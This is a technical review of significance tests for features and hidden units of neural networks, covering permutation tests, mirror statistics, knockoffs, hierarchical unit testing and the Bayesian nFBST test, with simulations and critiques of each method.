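Five of the six rates for networks are about half the nominal level, so the test is somewhat conservative. The last row is hard to interpret. Its outcome depends on products of neighbouring features, such as $x_3 x_4$, each included only when it has a certain sign. Setting the fourth coefficient to zero removes $x_4 x_1$ but leaves $x_3 x_4$, so the tested feature $x_4$ still affects the outcome in the published formula. If the simulation followed that formula, the rates in the last row measure power, which is very low.

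When the tested feature had a nonzero coefficient, all methods had similar power for straight lines, though the simpler models did slightly better when the effect was weak. Linear regression lost much of its power for smooth curves. The networks were clearly best for truncated products, but this comparison favours them because an additive model with one curve per feature cannot represent a product of two features.

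### Testing for a curved effect

A linear effect has the same slope everywhere, so the null hypothesis of the nonlinearity test is that the slope with respect to feature $j$ is some constant $c$, which may be zero.

Mandel and Barnett measure how far the slope departs from a constant by subtracting the average slope from the slope at each observation and fitting a smooth function to the differences. The test statistic is the mean of that function's squared coefficients, which is close to zero when the differences are random and larger when they follow a pattern.

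This null hypothesis allows feature $j$ to have a linear effect, which shuffling the feature would remove. So they first fit an additive model in which feature $j$ can have only a linear effect, while the other features can have nonlinear effects. They then shuffle the model's residuals, the parts of the outcome that it doesn't explain, and add them back to its fitted values. In the resulting data, feature $j$ has a linear effect by construction. They retrain the network on each of 500 such data sets and compare the statistics as before.

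Their simulation used 500 observations of five independent features, a network with 40 hidden units, and 300 simulated data sets:

| Term in the outcome | Share of data sets in which the test rejected a straight line |
|---|---|
| $-0.2\,x_1$ | 0.05 |
| $0.2\,x_2^2$ | 1.00 |
| $-0.2\,x_3^3$ | 1.00 |
| $0.2 \sin(2x_4)$ | 0.86 |
| $-0.2\,\lvert x_5 \rvert$ | 0.94 |

The Type I error rate in the first row is exactly the nominal level, and power is high for every kind of curve. However, the outcome here is a sum of separate effects, as the additive model assumes. If two features interact, the model treats the interaction as noise unless the analyst adds it by hand, and Mandel and Barnett advise against adding interactions that involve the tested feature.

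A p-value above 0.05 in this test can mean a linear effect or no effect, so the analyst needs the association test to tell them apart.

### Concussion and Parkinson's disease

Mandel and Barnett applied both tests to 544 observations from a study of concussion in teenagers. One network predicted the number of symptoms from a symptom severity score, an emotional symptom score, a delayed memory test and age. The severity and emotional scores were significant ($p < 0.001$), while memory ($p = 0.702$) and age ($p = 0.428$) were not. The effect of severity was curved, but the effect of the emotional score showed no sign of curvature ($p = 0.912$).

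Another network predicted the total score on a symptom questionnaire. Headache and dizziness were significant, with no evidence of curvature, while two measures of the pupil's response to light were not significant. The total includes the headache and dizziness scores, so their effects are linear by definition. The example is therefore a useful check of the method but not new evidence about concussion.

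They also tested five genes in 2,890 people, of whom 1,760 had Parkinson's disease. The network and the two simpler models agreed on every gene at the 5% level:

| Gene | Network | Linear model | Additive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNCA | < 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.003 |
| PLXNA4 | 0.010 | 0.014 | 0.013 |
| SPPL3 | 0.086 | 0.058 | 0.102 |
| HBB | 0.756 | 0.652 | 0.292 |
| CD4 | 0.410 | 0.919 | 0.873 |

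HBB and CD4 served as comparisons because earlier research links them to other conditions. SNCA and PLXNA4 would also remain significant after a Benjamini-Hochberg correction over the five genes. But linear regression gives the same answer in a fraction of a second, while the permutation test has to retrain the network hundreds of times for each gene.

The network p-values reported as below 0.001 are a little too precise. All the others are multiples of 0.002, which is what 500 permutations would give. "Less than 0.001" therefore probably means none of the 500 shuffled statistics reached the real statistic. A common convention counts the real data as one of the permutations, which would make the p-value $1/501$, or about 0.002.

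### Why correlated features cause false positives

Another simulation varied the correlation between a tested feature that had no effect and seven features that did. When the features were independent, the association test rejected the null hypothesis in 5% of data sets. This rate rose to 9% at an average correlation of 0.13 and to 32% at 0.60.

Mandel and Barnett attribute the failure to the shuffling, which breaks the correlations between the tested feature and the others. A network trained on the real data can shift weight between correlated features with little loss of accuracy, so the slope for an irrelevant feature varies a lot from sample to sample. The slope varies less when the network is trained on shuffled data, which makes the real slope look unusually large by comparison.

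The same effect occurs in linear regression, where we can calculate its size. If eight features have pairwise correlations of 0.60, the standard deviation of an irrelevant slope is about 1.5 times as large in the real data as in the shuffled data. That alone raises a nominal 5% error rate to about 19%. Mandel and Barnett also penalised large weights during training, which probably made the problem worse, because such a penalty tends to spread weight over correlated features, including irrelevant ones.

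The simulation's higher correlations came from the questionnaire that includes headache and dizziness. Those two items certainly affect the total, so the conclusion about them is reliable. The result for the emotional score in the other network is less reliable because that score probably overlaps with symptom severity.

Many analysts shuffle a feature without retraining and measure how much the existing model's predictions worsen. Correlated features cause a different problem here, because shuffling one creates combinations the model has never seen, such as a very large house with one room. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) argues that the resulting importance scores can be very misleading for neural networks and random forests, though they remain accurate for linear models. Retraining removes the extrapolation but not the mismatch between real and shuffled slopes.

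### Shuffling the outcome instead

Biswas and colleagues (2025), in *A Target Permutation Test for Statistical Significance of Feature Importance*, shuffle the outcome and leave the features unchanged. They compare each feature's mean absolute slope, the test statistic, with its values in networks trained on shuffled outcomes. This preserves the correlations between features and lets them use one set of retrained networks to test every feature. Shuffling each of the 68 features in the Merced house data 500 times instead would require training 34,000 networks.

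However, shuffling the outcome changes the null hypothesis, because the test compares each feature with data in which no feature has any effect. Biswas and colleagues acknowledge that the test cannot isolate what one feature contributes given the others.

The test also loses power when other features have strong effects. In one simulation, the outcome is $0.8X_1 + 0.6X_2 + 0.7X_3$ plus noise with variance 1. The three features together contribute a variance of 1.49, and shuffling the outcome turns all of it into noise. The shuffled data therefore have about 2.5 times the noise variance of the original data, and a network trained on them tends to have larger spurious slopes. In the corresponding linear regression, a nominal 5% test would reject a true null hypothesis only about 0.2% of the time.

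Their results fit this explanation. Irrelevant features often had p-values close to 1, which points to a test that is too conservative, as it did in the simulation by Fallahgoul and colleagues. Biswas and colleagues instead interpret these p-values as a strong ability to identify random features. In a simulation where $X_1$ had a coefficient of 1, the test missed two other relevant features when their coefficients fell below about 0.12.

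An irrelevant feature stayed non-significant even when its correlation with the relevant features was 0.9, which is encouraging. But Biswas and colleagues report p-values rather than rejection rates over many data sets, so the error rate is unknown.

They also used the test to select features in twelve real data sets, with 200 permutations each. On a credit-scoring data set, 12 of the 23 features were enough to match the performance of the full set. This shows that the test can discard features a model doesn't need, but it is weak evidence about the test's calibration, because a model can often do without a relevant feature if a similar one remains.

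### Controlling false discoveries by splitting the data

Permutation p-values take a lot of computation when there are many features. Suppose only one of 500 features has an effect. To report it with the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure at 5%, we need a p-value of at most 0.0001, which takes about 10,000 permutations. Testing all 500 features this way would require training five million networks. Some procedures avoid p-values and instead estimate the number of false discoveries from the symmetry of a statistic around zero.

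Sawaya (2025), in *Provable FDR Control for Deep Feature Selection*, randomly splits the training data into two halves and trains a separate network on each. For each feature, the sensitivity $\xi_j$ is the sum of the slopes over all observations in that half, with their signs. The two sensitivities $\xi_{j1}$ and $\xi_{j2}$ form a "mirror statistic", for example

$$M_j = \mathrm{sign}(\xi_{j1}\,\xi_{j2}) \, \min\bigl(|\xi_{j1}|, |\xi_{j2}|\bigr).$$

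A relevant feature should have the same sign in both halves, which makes $M_j$ large and positive. For an irrelevant feature, the signs agree only by chance, so $M_j$ is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of features below $-u$ therefore estimates the number of irrelevant features above $u$. If 40 features lie above $u$ and 4 lie below $-u$, the estimated share of false discoveries is $4/40 = 10\%$. The cutoff is the smallest $u$ for which this estimate is at most the target.

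The null hypothesis for each feature is that the feature is independent of the outcome given all the other features. Sawaya proves that, under certain assumptions, the false discovery rate stays at or below its target as the number of features grows.

The proof uses rotations. It assumes that the outcome depends on the features only through a few weighted sums, and that rotating the features without changing those sums leaves the features' distribution the same. If the first layer's starting weights are also equally likely to point in any direction, training on rotated data produces rotated first-layer weights and identical predictions. The sensitivities are therefore equally likely to point in any direction unrelated to the outcome. With many features, the sensitivity to each irrelevant feature is approximately normal with mean zero.

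This argument holds at every step of training and, unlike large-sample theory for the best-fitting network, doesn't require the network to reach an optimum. It also covers convolutional networks and transformers whose first layer is fully connected. But the number of training steps must be fixed in advance, so the theorem doesn't cover early stopping based on the same data.

The assumption about rotations is much more restrictive. Independent normal features with equal variances satisfy it, but it rules out discrete features and some forms of correlation. The theorem also assumes that the network already ranks the features well. At a target of 10%, its signal condition implies that relevant features make up more than about 82% of a top-ranked group containing a fixed fraction of all features. This excludes problems where only a tiny share of the features matters, which are common in genetics.

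In the main comparison, half of the 500 features were relevant and the target FDR was 10%. Each cell shows the FDR followed by the power, averaged over 20 runs with independent normal features. The Neural Gaussian Mirror, an earlier method, adds random perturbations to the features and computes mirror statistics from the weights.

| Observations | Fully connected network | Recurrent network | Neural Gaussian Mirror |
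|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.075 / 0.830 | 0.101 / 1.000 | 0.086 / 0.851 |
| 1,000 | 0.060 / 0.186 | 0.072 / 0.637 | 0.131 / 0.658 |
| 500 | 0.087 / 0.031 | 0.047 / 0.040 | 0.242 / 0.380 |

The FDR stays near or below 10% for Sawaya's method, but its power drops sharply with fewer observations. With 500, the fully connected network finds about 8 of the 250 relevant features, partly because the method splits the data and each network uses only half of the observations. The older method finds more, but its FDR exceeds the target, although Sawaya had to simplify that method to make the experiment feasible. Two further designs violated some of the theorem's assumptions without raising the FDR much, but neither design included an irrelevant feature strongly correlated with a relevant one.

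Sawaya points out that the signed sum can also miss a feature whose effect is symmetric, because its positive and negative slopes cancel. In Horel and Giesecke's eight-feature simulation, the average slope is zero for every relevant feature except $X_7$, so this method would miss the same six features as the t-test in a linear model. Squaring the slopes would prevent the cancellation, but it would also remove the random signs that the procedure depends on.

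### Knockoffs

Barber and Candès introduced knockoffs in 2015 as another way to obtain a symmetric statistic. A knockoff is an artificial copy of a feature that preserves its correlations with the other features but has no effect of its own on the outcome. A shuffled feature lacks those correlations, so shuffling fails when features are correlated. In the house-price example, a knockoff of the number of rooms would be as strongly correlated with floor area as the real number of rooms is.

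More precisely, swapping any feature with its knockoff must leave the joint distribution of all features and knockoffs unchanged, and the analyst must create the knockoffs without using the outcome. The analyst then trains a model on the originals and the knockoffs together and computes an importance score for each feature, $z_j$, and for its knockoff, $\tilde z_j$. One possible statistic is

$$W_j = \begin{cases} \max(z_j, \tilde z_j) & \text{if } z_j \ge \tilde z_j, \\ -\max(z_j, \tilde z_j) & \text{if } z_j < \tilde z_j. \end{cases}$$

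If the outcome is independent of feature $j$ given the other features, the original and the knockoff are interchangeable, and $W_j$ is equally likely to be positive or negative. A relevant feature should score higher than its knockoff, making $W_j$ positive. As with mirror statistics, the analyst can choose a cutoff by comparing the numbers of large positive and large negative values. Burns and colleagues use this threshold in their one-shot feature test of single predictions.

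A version called knockoff+ adds one to the count of negative values. With valid knockoffs, it controls the FDR for any sample size and any relationship between features and outcome. Because of the added one, knockoff+ with a 10% target selects either no features or at least ten.

The difficult part is making the knockoffs, since an exact construction requires the joint distribution of the features. A simpler construction matches only their covariances. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the features $x$, the knockoffs $\tilde x$ must satisfy

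$$\mathrm{Cov}(\tilde x) = \Sigma, \qquad \mathrm{Cov}(x, \tilde x) = \Sigma - \mathrm{diag}(s).$$

The numbers $s_j$ control how much each knockoff differs from its original. A common choice is the smaller of 1 and twice the smallest eigenvalue of $\Sigma$. For two features with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.3, this gives $s_j = 1$, so each knockoff is uncorrelated with its original. If the correlation is 0.9, then $s_j = 0.2$, and each knockoff has a correlation of 0.8 with its original. A relevant feature's importance score is then less likely to exceed its knockoff's, so strong correlation between features reduces power.

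Liao, Shi and Xie (2026), in *Knockoffs-based False Discovery Rate Control and Simplification for Deep Neural Networks*, apply this covariance-matching construction to networks. They use the training data throughout and score features by weights instead of gradients. They train the network under increasingly strong penalties on the absolute values of the weights and record the largest penalty at which each weight remains nonzero. A feature's score is the sum of these penalties over its connections to the first hidden layer.

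A second version multiplies the score by the product of all the network's weight matrices, which accounts for the later layers but ignores the nonlinearities between them. Because results vary between training runs, Liao and colleagues repeat the selection ten times and keep the features that appear in at least half the runs.

With 100 normally distributed features, 33 of them relevant, and a target FDR of 10%, the first-layer version found 43% of the relevant features with no false discoveries. The version with all layers found 94%, with an FDR of 15%. With voting, the first-layer version found 79%, still with no false discoveries. The original knockoff method for linear models found only 12% in the same setting.

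The results were less reliable in a three-class problem with ten relevant features, where the first-layer version with voting had an FDR of 29%. Liao and colleagues also report that the FDR can exceed its target when features follow skewed Gamma distributions. The knockoffs match the features' covariances but not their skewness, so an irrelevant feature and its knockoff are no longer interchangeable.

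The features in these simulations were all independent, so the experiments don't test knockoffs' main advantage over shuffling, which is their handling of correlated features.

### Testing units inside a fixed network

Hidden units can be tested much like input features, and they are often strongly correlated. *Localizing Predictive Concepts Encoded in Neural Representations via Hierarchical Testing* (2026) introduces CUTTIE, which tests groups of correlated units before individual ones.

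CUTTIE uses three separate samples. It trains the network on the first and then keeps the weights fixed. It uses the second to group the units of a layer into a tree, with the whole layer at the top, smaller and more strongly correlated clusters below, and single units at the bottom. It computes the p-values from the third, and treats only that sample as random because the network and the tree are already fixed.

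The null hypothesis for a cluster $C$ is that the outcome is independent of the scores of the units in $C$, given the scores of all other units in the layer. A unit's score can be its activation or its relevance to a prediction, calculated with a version of LRP for hidden units. Activations can reveal information that the network contains but never uses, while relevance scores are limited to units that affect the output.

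The test at each cluster predicts both the outcome and the cluster's scores from the other units' scores. If the two sets of prediction errors are correlated, the cluster carries information about the outcome that the other units' scores don't. Like the signed sum of gradients, this test can miss a relationship whose positive and negative parts cancel.

Testing starts at the top of the tree and continues into a cluster only after rejecting the null hypothesis for the larger cluster that contains it. In a layer of $M$ units, the procedure rejects for cluster $C$ if

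$$p_C \, \frac{M}{|C|} \le \alpha .$$

With eight units and $\alpha = 0.05$, the whole layer needs a p-value of at most 0.05, a pair needs 0.0125, and a single unit needs 0.00625. Like the Bonferroni correction, the procedure limits the probability of making any false rejection, in this case anywhere in the tree.

A simulation with artificial DNA sequences used 32 units, each of which detected a short pattern. Eight units detected patterns that affected both the outcome and the network's predictions. Another eight carried real information that the network did not use, eight were shortcuts that the network used although they carried no real information, and the last eight were neither informative nor used. Over 200 repetitions, the rate of false rejections stayed close to 5%. With enough data, testing activations identified all 16 informative units, while testing relevance scores identified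 only the eight that the network also used. Picking the units with the largest relevance scores, without a test, selected a wrong one almost every time.

CUTTIE found nearly every pair of informative units whose patterns had a correlation of 0.9, even in small samples. It needed at least 2,000 sequences to identify the individual units from activations, and 4,000 from relevance scores. When two units are nearly identical, reporting the pair is more honest than choosing one.

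In another version of the simulation, however, some shortcut patterns tended to occur together with informative patterns that the network ignored. Units that the network ignores have no relevance scores, so the test on relevance scores could not account for their information. With enough data, it rejected the null hypothesis for the shortcuts. These rejections were correct because the shortcuts did predict the outcome given the available scores, even though the shortcut patterns had no effect on it.

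On real data, CUTTIE was applied to a convolutional network that predicts how accessible DNA is in 12 cell types of zebrafish embryos. It selected 112 of the 352 units in the network's five convolutional layers, using relevance scores, with differences between cell types as the outcome. Several first-layer units matched known regulatory patterns, such as GATA2 in the endoderm, although the training data contained no information about those patterns. The analysis used 18,000 DNA segments chosen for large differences between cell types, so its error guarantee applies to such segments, not to the whole genome.

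## How the full Bayesian test works for a population and for one instance

Liu and colleagues propose nFBST, a procedure that can test a feature's significance for one input, a sub-population or the whole population. The test statistic can be the gradient, LRP, DeepLIFT or LIME. The analyst fits a probability distribution over networks, then checks whether zero is a plausible value for the attribution under that distribution. A permutation test, by contrast, retrains the network hundreds of times and gives only one result for the whole population.

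### Avoiding the null distribution

According to Liu and colleagues, a null distribution is easy to derive if the analyst assumes a simple form for $f_0$, such as a straight line, but that assumption is probably wrong. Allowing functions as flexible as a neural network makes the derivation very hard or impossible. They accept that Horel and Giesecke found a provable solution, but object that it is difficult to compute and covers a limited class of functions.

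The objection is fair, but it doesn't apply to permutation tests, which need no derivation either. The Bayesian approach also needs the posterior distribution of the weights, which is their probability distribution given the data. Nobody can compute this exactly for a realistic network, so the analyst has to approximate it instead of a null distribution.

### A test for gaming machines

The full Bayesian significance test came out of a consulting job in which two statisticians at the University of São Paulo had to certify that gaming machines worked as Brazilian law and the manufacturers' descriptions required. They could not inspect the software, only observe the machines' inputs and outputs. Many of the requirements were precise hypotheses, such as that a probability exactly equaled a stated value.

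Precise hypotheses are hard to test in Bayesian statistics because a continuous posterior gives any single value a probability of zero. The usual remedy, the Bayes factor, requires the analyst to give the hypothesis a positive prior probability, and the two statisticians had no criterion for choosing one. They also disliked p-values, which don't take the alternative hypothesis into account.

Pereira and Stern (1999), in *Evidence and Credibility*, compare densities instead. They find the highest posterior density among parameter values that satisfy the null hypothesis, then take the set of all parameter values with a higher density. The evidence for the null hypothesis, $Ev(H_0)$, is one minus the posterior probability of that set. The test is "full" in that it uses only the posterior.

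*A Critical Evaluation of the FBST ev for Bayesian Hypothesis Testing* (Ly and Wagenmakers, 2021) gives an example with 15 successes in 20 trials. The null hypothesis is a success rate of 0.5, and the prior is uniform. The posterior density at 0.5 is 0.31. All rates between 0.5 and 0.92 have a higher density, with a total posterior probability of 0.98, so the evidence for the null hypothesis is 0.02. Pereira and Stern report a p-value of 0.03 for the mirror-image case of five successes. With ten successes, no rate has a higher density than 0.5, so the evidence is 1.

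### From a distribution over networks to a number

In nFBST the parameter of interest is an attribution $\eta$, and the null hypothesis is $\eta = 0$. For one feature and one input, the procedure is:

1. Fit a Bayesian neural network, which has a probability distribution $q(\theta)$ over its weights $\theta$ instead of one fixed value for each.
2. Draw $M$ sets of weights from $q$. Each set is an ordinary network.
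3. Compute the feature's attribution in each network, which gives $\eta_1, \dots, \eta_M$.
4. Estimate the density of the attribution by placing a small bell curve on each $\eta_i$ and averaging the curves. This is called kernel density estimation.
5. Find the share of the $\eta_i$ whose estimated density is higher than the density at zero, and subtract it from one.

Written out, the result is

$$Ev(H_0) \approx 1 - \frac{1}{M} \sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbb{1}\bigl[\, p(\eta_i \mid \mathcal{D}) > p(0 \mid \mathcal{D}) \,\bigr],$$

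where $\mathcal{D}$ is the training data and the indicator $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Values near 0 are evidence against the null hypothesis, and Liu and colleagues read values near 1 as support for it.

The first step uses variational inference, which replaces the intractable posterior with the closest member of a simpler family. Liu and colleagues choose diagonal Gaussians, so each weight has its own mean and variance and is independent of all the others. Training minimises

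$$-\mathrm{E}_{q}\bigl[\log P(\mathcal{D} \mid \theta)\bigr] + \mathrm{KL}\bigl(q(\theta) \,\|\, \pi(\theta)\bigr).$$

The first term rewards a good fit and, in a regression, behaves like mean squared error. The second measures how far $q$ is from the prior $\pi$, which is also a diagonal Gaussian, and discourages extreme weights much as ordinary regularisation does.

A diagonal Gaussian can't represent trade-offs between weights, such as a larger weight on floor area offsetting a smaller one on the number of rooms, and it tends to make the posterior too narrow. The published software, *The code of AAAI'24 paper nFBST* (2024), partly compensates by training three Bayesian networks and pooling their draws to widen the range of weights.

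Steps 1 to 3 have precedents. *B-LRP*, the method in *How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020), draws networks from an approximate posterior, runs LRP on each, and displays a chosen percentile of the resulting heatmaps. *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021) extends the idea to any attribution method. nFBST adds the comparison with zero.

The network doesn't always have to be Bayesian either. Chen, Yu and Muttaqi (2026), in *Post-Hoc Uncertainty-Aware Explanations for Deployed Power Quality Disturbance Classifiers via Laplace Approximation*, start with an ordinary trained network that classifies faults in electrical voltage. Without retraining it, they place a Gaussian around its weights, with a width based on the curvature of the loss. For each network sampled from this Gaussian, they slide a window of one voltage cycle along the signal, set the values inside it to zero, and record the change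 in output. When they vary only the last layer's weights, the calculation takes about as much computation as explaining a single network. They report percentiles rather than a test, but an analyst could use the same draws in steps 4 and 5.

### How full is the test?

Pereira and Stern compare densities over all the parameters at once, whereas nFBST compares densities of a single number, the attribution. Pereira, Stern and Wechsler (2008), in *Can a Significance Test Be Genuinely Bayesian?*, warn against such shortcuts with a two-parameter example. The joint density of $x$ and $y$ is highest where $x = 0$, but $y$ has its narrowest range there, so the marginal density of $x$ is lowest at $x = 0$. The evidence for $x = 0$ is therefore 1 when the test uses both parameters and 0 when it uses only $x$.

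For a neural network, however, the shortcut is hard to avoid. Ly and Wagenmakers quote a large-sample formula that relates the evidence to the number of parameters. If a single parameter is three posterior standard deviations from its hypothesised value, the evidence for the null hypothesis is 0.0027. An equally strong departure gives 0.53 in a model with ten parameters and practically 1 in a model with 100, so a test over thousands of weights would almost never reject the null hypothesis.

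### The Gaussian case

If the attribution has a normal posterior with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, the evidence has a simple formula. The density is symmetric around $m$, so the values denser than zero are those between 0 and $2m$. The probability outside this interval is

$$Ev(H_0) = 2\,\Phi\!\left(-\frac{|m|}{s}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Madruga, Pereira and Stern (2003), in *Bayesian evidence test for precise hypotheses*, derive the equivalent formula for the mean of normal data.

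Suppose the slope for the floor area of one house has a posterior mean of 0.3. If the standard deviation is 0.1, the evidence for a zero slope is 0.0027, and an analyst using a 0.05 threshold would reject the null hypothesis. If it is 0.2, the evidence is 0.134, and the analyst would not. The mean is the same, so the results differ only because the sampled networks disagree more in the second case. A posterior approximation that is too narrow by a factor of two can therefore make an insignificant feature appear significant.

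The formula is the same as for a two-sided p-value, with the posterior standard deviation in place of the standard error. Ly and Wagenmakers note that the evidence and the p-value are equal for the mean of normal data with known variance and a flat prior. In the Gaussian case, the evidence is below 0.05 exactly when the central 95% of the posterior excludes zero, so percentiles like those of Chen and colleagues would lead to the same decision.

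The evidence depends only on the ratio $|m|/s$, which makes high values hard to interpret. A slope of 0.01 with a standard deviation of 0.01 gives evidence of 0.32, and so does a slope of 5 with a standard deviation of 5. In the first case the feature has almost no effect on the output for this input, while in the second the networks leave the effect very uncertain. When $m = 0$, the evidence is 1 however large $s$ is. Ly and Wagenmakers conclude from similar examples that the measure can't distinguish evidence that an effect is absent from a lack of evidence.

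The posterior need not be normal, and its shape can change the result. Suppose half of the sampled networks give slopes close to 0.5 and the other half give slopes close to −0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each group. The mean is zero, so the Gaussian formula would give evidence of 1 for a zero slope. But hardly any network has a slope near zero, and the density-based calculation gives less than 0.000001. The low value is sensible because the feature matters in nearly every network, and only the direction of its effect differs. Pooling three separately trained networks could produce a similar gap around zero, so pooling does not always raise the evidence.

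### What zero means for each attribution

The four variants of nFBST differ only in step 3, but this changes the null hypothesis.

| Variant | A score of zero means | Automatically zero when |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-nFBST | the function is flat in this feature at this input | never |
| LRP-nFBST | the feature receives no net relevance | the feature's value is 0 |
| DeepLIFT-nFBST | the feature's difference from the baseline contributes nothing | the feature equals its baseline value |
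| LIME-nFBST | the fitted linear model has no slope in this feature | never exactly |

The gradient version is the easiest to interpret as a claim about $f_0$, because the slope of $f_0$ does not depend on which network the analyst fits. But the gradient can be zero for a feature whose effect has saturated.

*Full Bayesian Significance Testing for Neural Networks in Traffic Forecasting* (2024) applies the gradient version of the test to a network with many outputs. Each test concerns the slope of one sensor's predicted speed with respect to the speed at another sensor at an earlier time. With an hour of history and an hour of forecasts in five-minute steps, every ordered pair of sensors has 144 such slopes.

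LRP multiplies each weight by the feature's value, so a feature with the value 0 gets a score of 0 in every sampled network. The evidence for the null hypothesis is then 1, regardless of the data. This may be reasonable for a black background pixel, but not for a temperature of 0 °C. Subtracting the average from a feature makes the score 0 at the average value instead. With DeepLIFT, the user sets this value explicitly by choosing a baseline. If the baseline is the average house, DeepLIFT-nFBST can't find floor area significant for a house of average size.

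Some LRP rules can also give different scores for networks that compute the same function. In the earlier example, $f(a, b) = \mathrm{ReLU}(2a - b)$ at $a = b = 1$, the split rule with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$ gives scores of 1 and 0. Suppose the network gains a cancelling pair of hidden units, like those that undermined the early tests on weights, which both compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(5a + 5b)$ and have outgoing weights of 1 and −1. The function stays the same, but the split rule ignores the negative contribution, so the scores become 0.55 and 0.45. The spread of LRP scores across sampled networks can therefore include differences unrelated to $f_0$.

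The basic LRP rule avoids this problem in ReLU networks, where it equals the gradient multiplied by the input. The nFBST software also offers that product as an option, and its documentation describes the results as similar to LRP's.

LIME's random perturbations add sampling noise to the scores. If the slopes vary across networks with a standard deviation of 0.1 and LIME's sampling noise has a standard deviation of 0.17, the combined standard deviation is about 0.2. With a mean slope of 0.3, this raises the evidence from 0.0027 to about 0.13. The analyst can reduce the noise by using more perturbed inputs, but this requires more computation for every sampled network.

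### Why a squared gradient doesn't work

For the global test, Liu and colleagues decide against using Horel and Giesecke's mean squared slope as $\eta$ and calculating the evidence as before. They start from this statistic but argue that it captures too little information when its distribution is complex.

There is a more basic problem, which the following derivation shows. A mean of squares is never negative, and in a sampled network it is almost never exactly zero, even for an irrelevant feature. Suppose the slopes at $k$ observations are independent across the posterior, each with mean zero and standard deviation $s$. Their mean square $t$ then follows a scaled chi-square distribution, with a density near zero proportional to

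$$t^{\,k/2 - 1}.$$

For $k \ge 3$, this density is zero at $t = 0$ and higher at every positive value, so the evidence for the null hypothesis is 0, even though the posterior for each slope is centred exactly on zero. With $k = 50$, zero is five standard deviations below the mean of $t$. Real slopes are correlated across observations, which lowers the effective $k$, but with only a few independent directions, every feature would still test as significant.

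A single squared slope has the opposite problem, because its density is infinite at zero. No other value has a higher density, so the exact evidence is 1 for every feature, though a kernel estimate would smooth the spike. Madruga and colleagues note that the original evidence measure can change when the same parameter is expressed on another scale. They fix this by dividing the posterior density by a reference density before comparing values, but Liu and colleagues use the original version.

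An earlier Bayesian method keeps the squared slopes and corrects for their bias. In *Variable Selection with Rigorous Uncertainty Quantification using Deep Bayesian Neural Networks*, Jeremiah Zhe Liu (2019) points out that an uncorrected credible interval for the mean squared slope never includes zero, even when the true value is zero. He subtracts an estimate of the bias and selects a feature if the corrected 95% interval excludes zero.

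He proves that these intervals have the right coverage in large samples. But the limiting variance in his theorem is zero when $f_0$ is flat in the feature, because the first-order term vanishes, as it did for Horel and Giesecke. The theorem therefore doesn't determine how wide the interval should be for an irrelevant feature.

The method still did well in simulations with 500 observations and 200 features, five of them relevant, where its average F1 score was 0.92. F1 combines the share of selected features that are relevant with the share of relevant features found. A linear model with knockoffs scored 0.87 and a random forest test scored 0.70. Liu sampled the posterior by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which is usually more accurate than variational inference but can be too slow for large data sets.

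### From many instances to a global verdict

Liu and colleagues calculate the evidence separately for each instance, rather than averaging the slopes, and combine the results in a quantile they call quantile-based global significance (Q-GS). The analyst chooses a threshold $\lambda$ (unrelated to Horel and Giesecke's $\lambda_j$), and Q-GS is the evidence value that a share $\lambda$ of the instances reach or exceed. Liu and colleagues use $\lambda = 0.5$ in their experiments, which makes Q-GS the median.

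Suppose the evidence for the null hypothesis at five houses is 0.90, 0.62, 0.04, 0.03 and 0.01. The median is 0.04, which suggests that the feature is significant globally. At $\lambda = 0.2$, Q-GS would be 0.90, which would suggest that it is not. The choice of $\lambda$ determines how widespread an effect must be to count as global.

This differs from the hypothesis that Horel and Giesecke test. For example, if $f_0(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.5)$ and $x$ is standard normal, the slope is 1 for 31% of the population and 0 for the rest. The mean squared slope is therefore 0.31, and the feature is globally significant in their sense. But the median instance lies in the flat part, so Q-GS at $\lambda = 0.5$ will usually classify the feature as insignificant. With $\lambda = 0.8$, Q-GS could detect the effect, but irrelevant features would also get lower values and look more significant.

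Liu and colleagues define a local statistic that is also an integral of squared slopes, so it has the same problem at zero. In practice, they examine a sub-population by plotting the instance-wise evidence within a range of the feature's values. An analyst who wants a single number could apply Q-GS to those instances alone, without training another network.

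## What the Bayesian test found in experiments and how far its evidence can be trusted

Liu and colleagues tried nFBST on simulated data, data on the heating needs of buildings, and images of handwritten digits. The simulations are the most informative because we know $f_0$ and can check which features the test gets right.

### The eight-feature function again

The experiment uses Horel and Giesecke's function with the features numbered from 0, so the cosine term becomes $\cos x_3$, the weak linear term becomes $0.1\,x_6$, and the feature with no effect is $x_7$. The noise has a standard deviation of 1, 100 times that in the original simulation. The table compares p-values from two classical tests with Q-GS, which here is the median evidence over all instances.

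| Feature | Bootstrap (p) | t-test (p) | Grad-nFBST | DeepLIFT-nFBST | LRP-nFBST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_0$ | < 0.001 | 0.442 | < 0.001 | < 0.001 | < 0.001 |
| $x_1$ | < 0.001 | 0.592 | 0.021 | < 0.001 | 0.020 |
| $x_2$ | < 0.001 | 0.598 | 0.029 | < 0.001 | 0.027 |
| $x_3$ | 0.027 | 0.838 | 0.011 | 0.043 | 0.010 |
| $x_4$ | < 0.001 | 0.604 | 0.005 | 0.007 | 0.003 |
| $x_5$ | < 0.001 | 0.559 | 0.006 | 0.010 | 0.007 |
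| $x_6$ | < 0.001 | < 0.001 | 0.278 | 0.203 | 0.273 |
| $x_7$ (no effect) | 0.383 | 0.922 | 0.637 | 0.637 | 0.617 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that every version of nFBST performs well, and $x_7$ does have the highest value in each nFBST column. But at a cutoff of 0.05, all three versions miss $x_6$, while the bootstrap, which resamples the data, classifies all eight features correctly. A likelihood ratio test did worst, with only $x_7$ significant ($p = 0.049$).

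Even the t-test in a linear model easily detects $x_6$, so the data contain plenty of information about it. Because its slope is 0.1 everywhere, a linear model can use every observation to estimate that slope. nFBST instead tests the slope separately at each instance and takes the median of the results, which is weak when most of them are weak. If the posterior is roughly Gaussian, evidence of 0.278 puts the slope only about 1.1 posterior standard deviations from zero.

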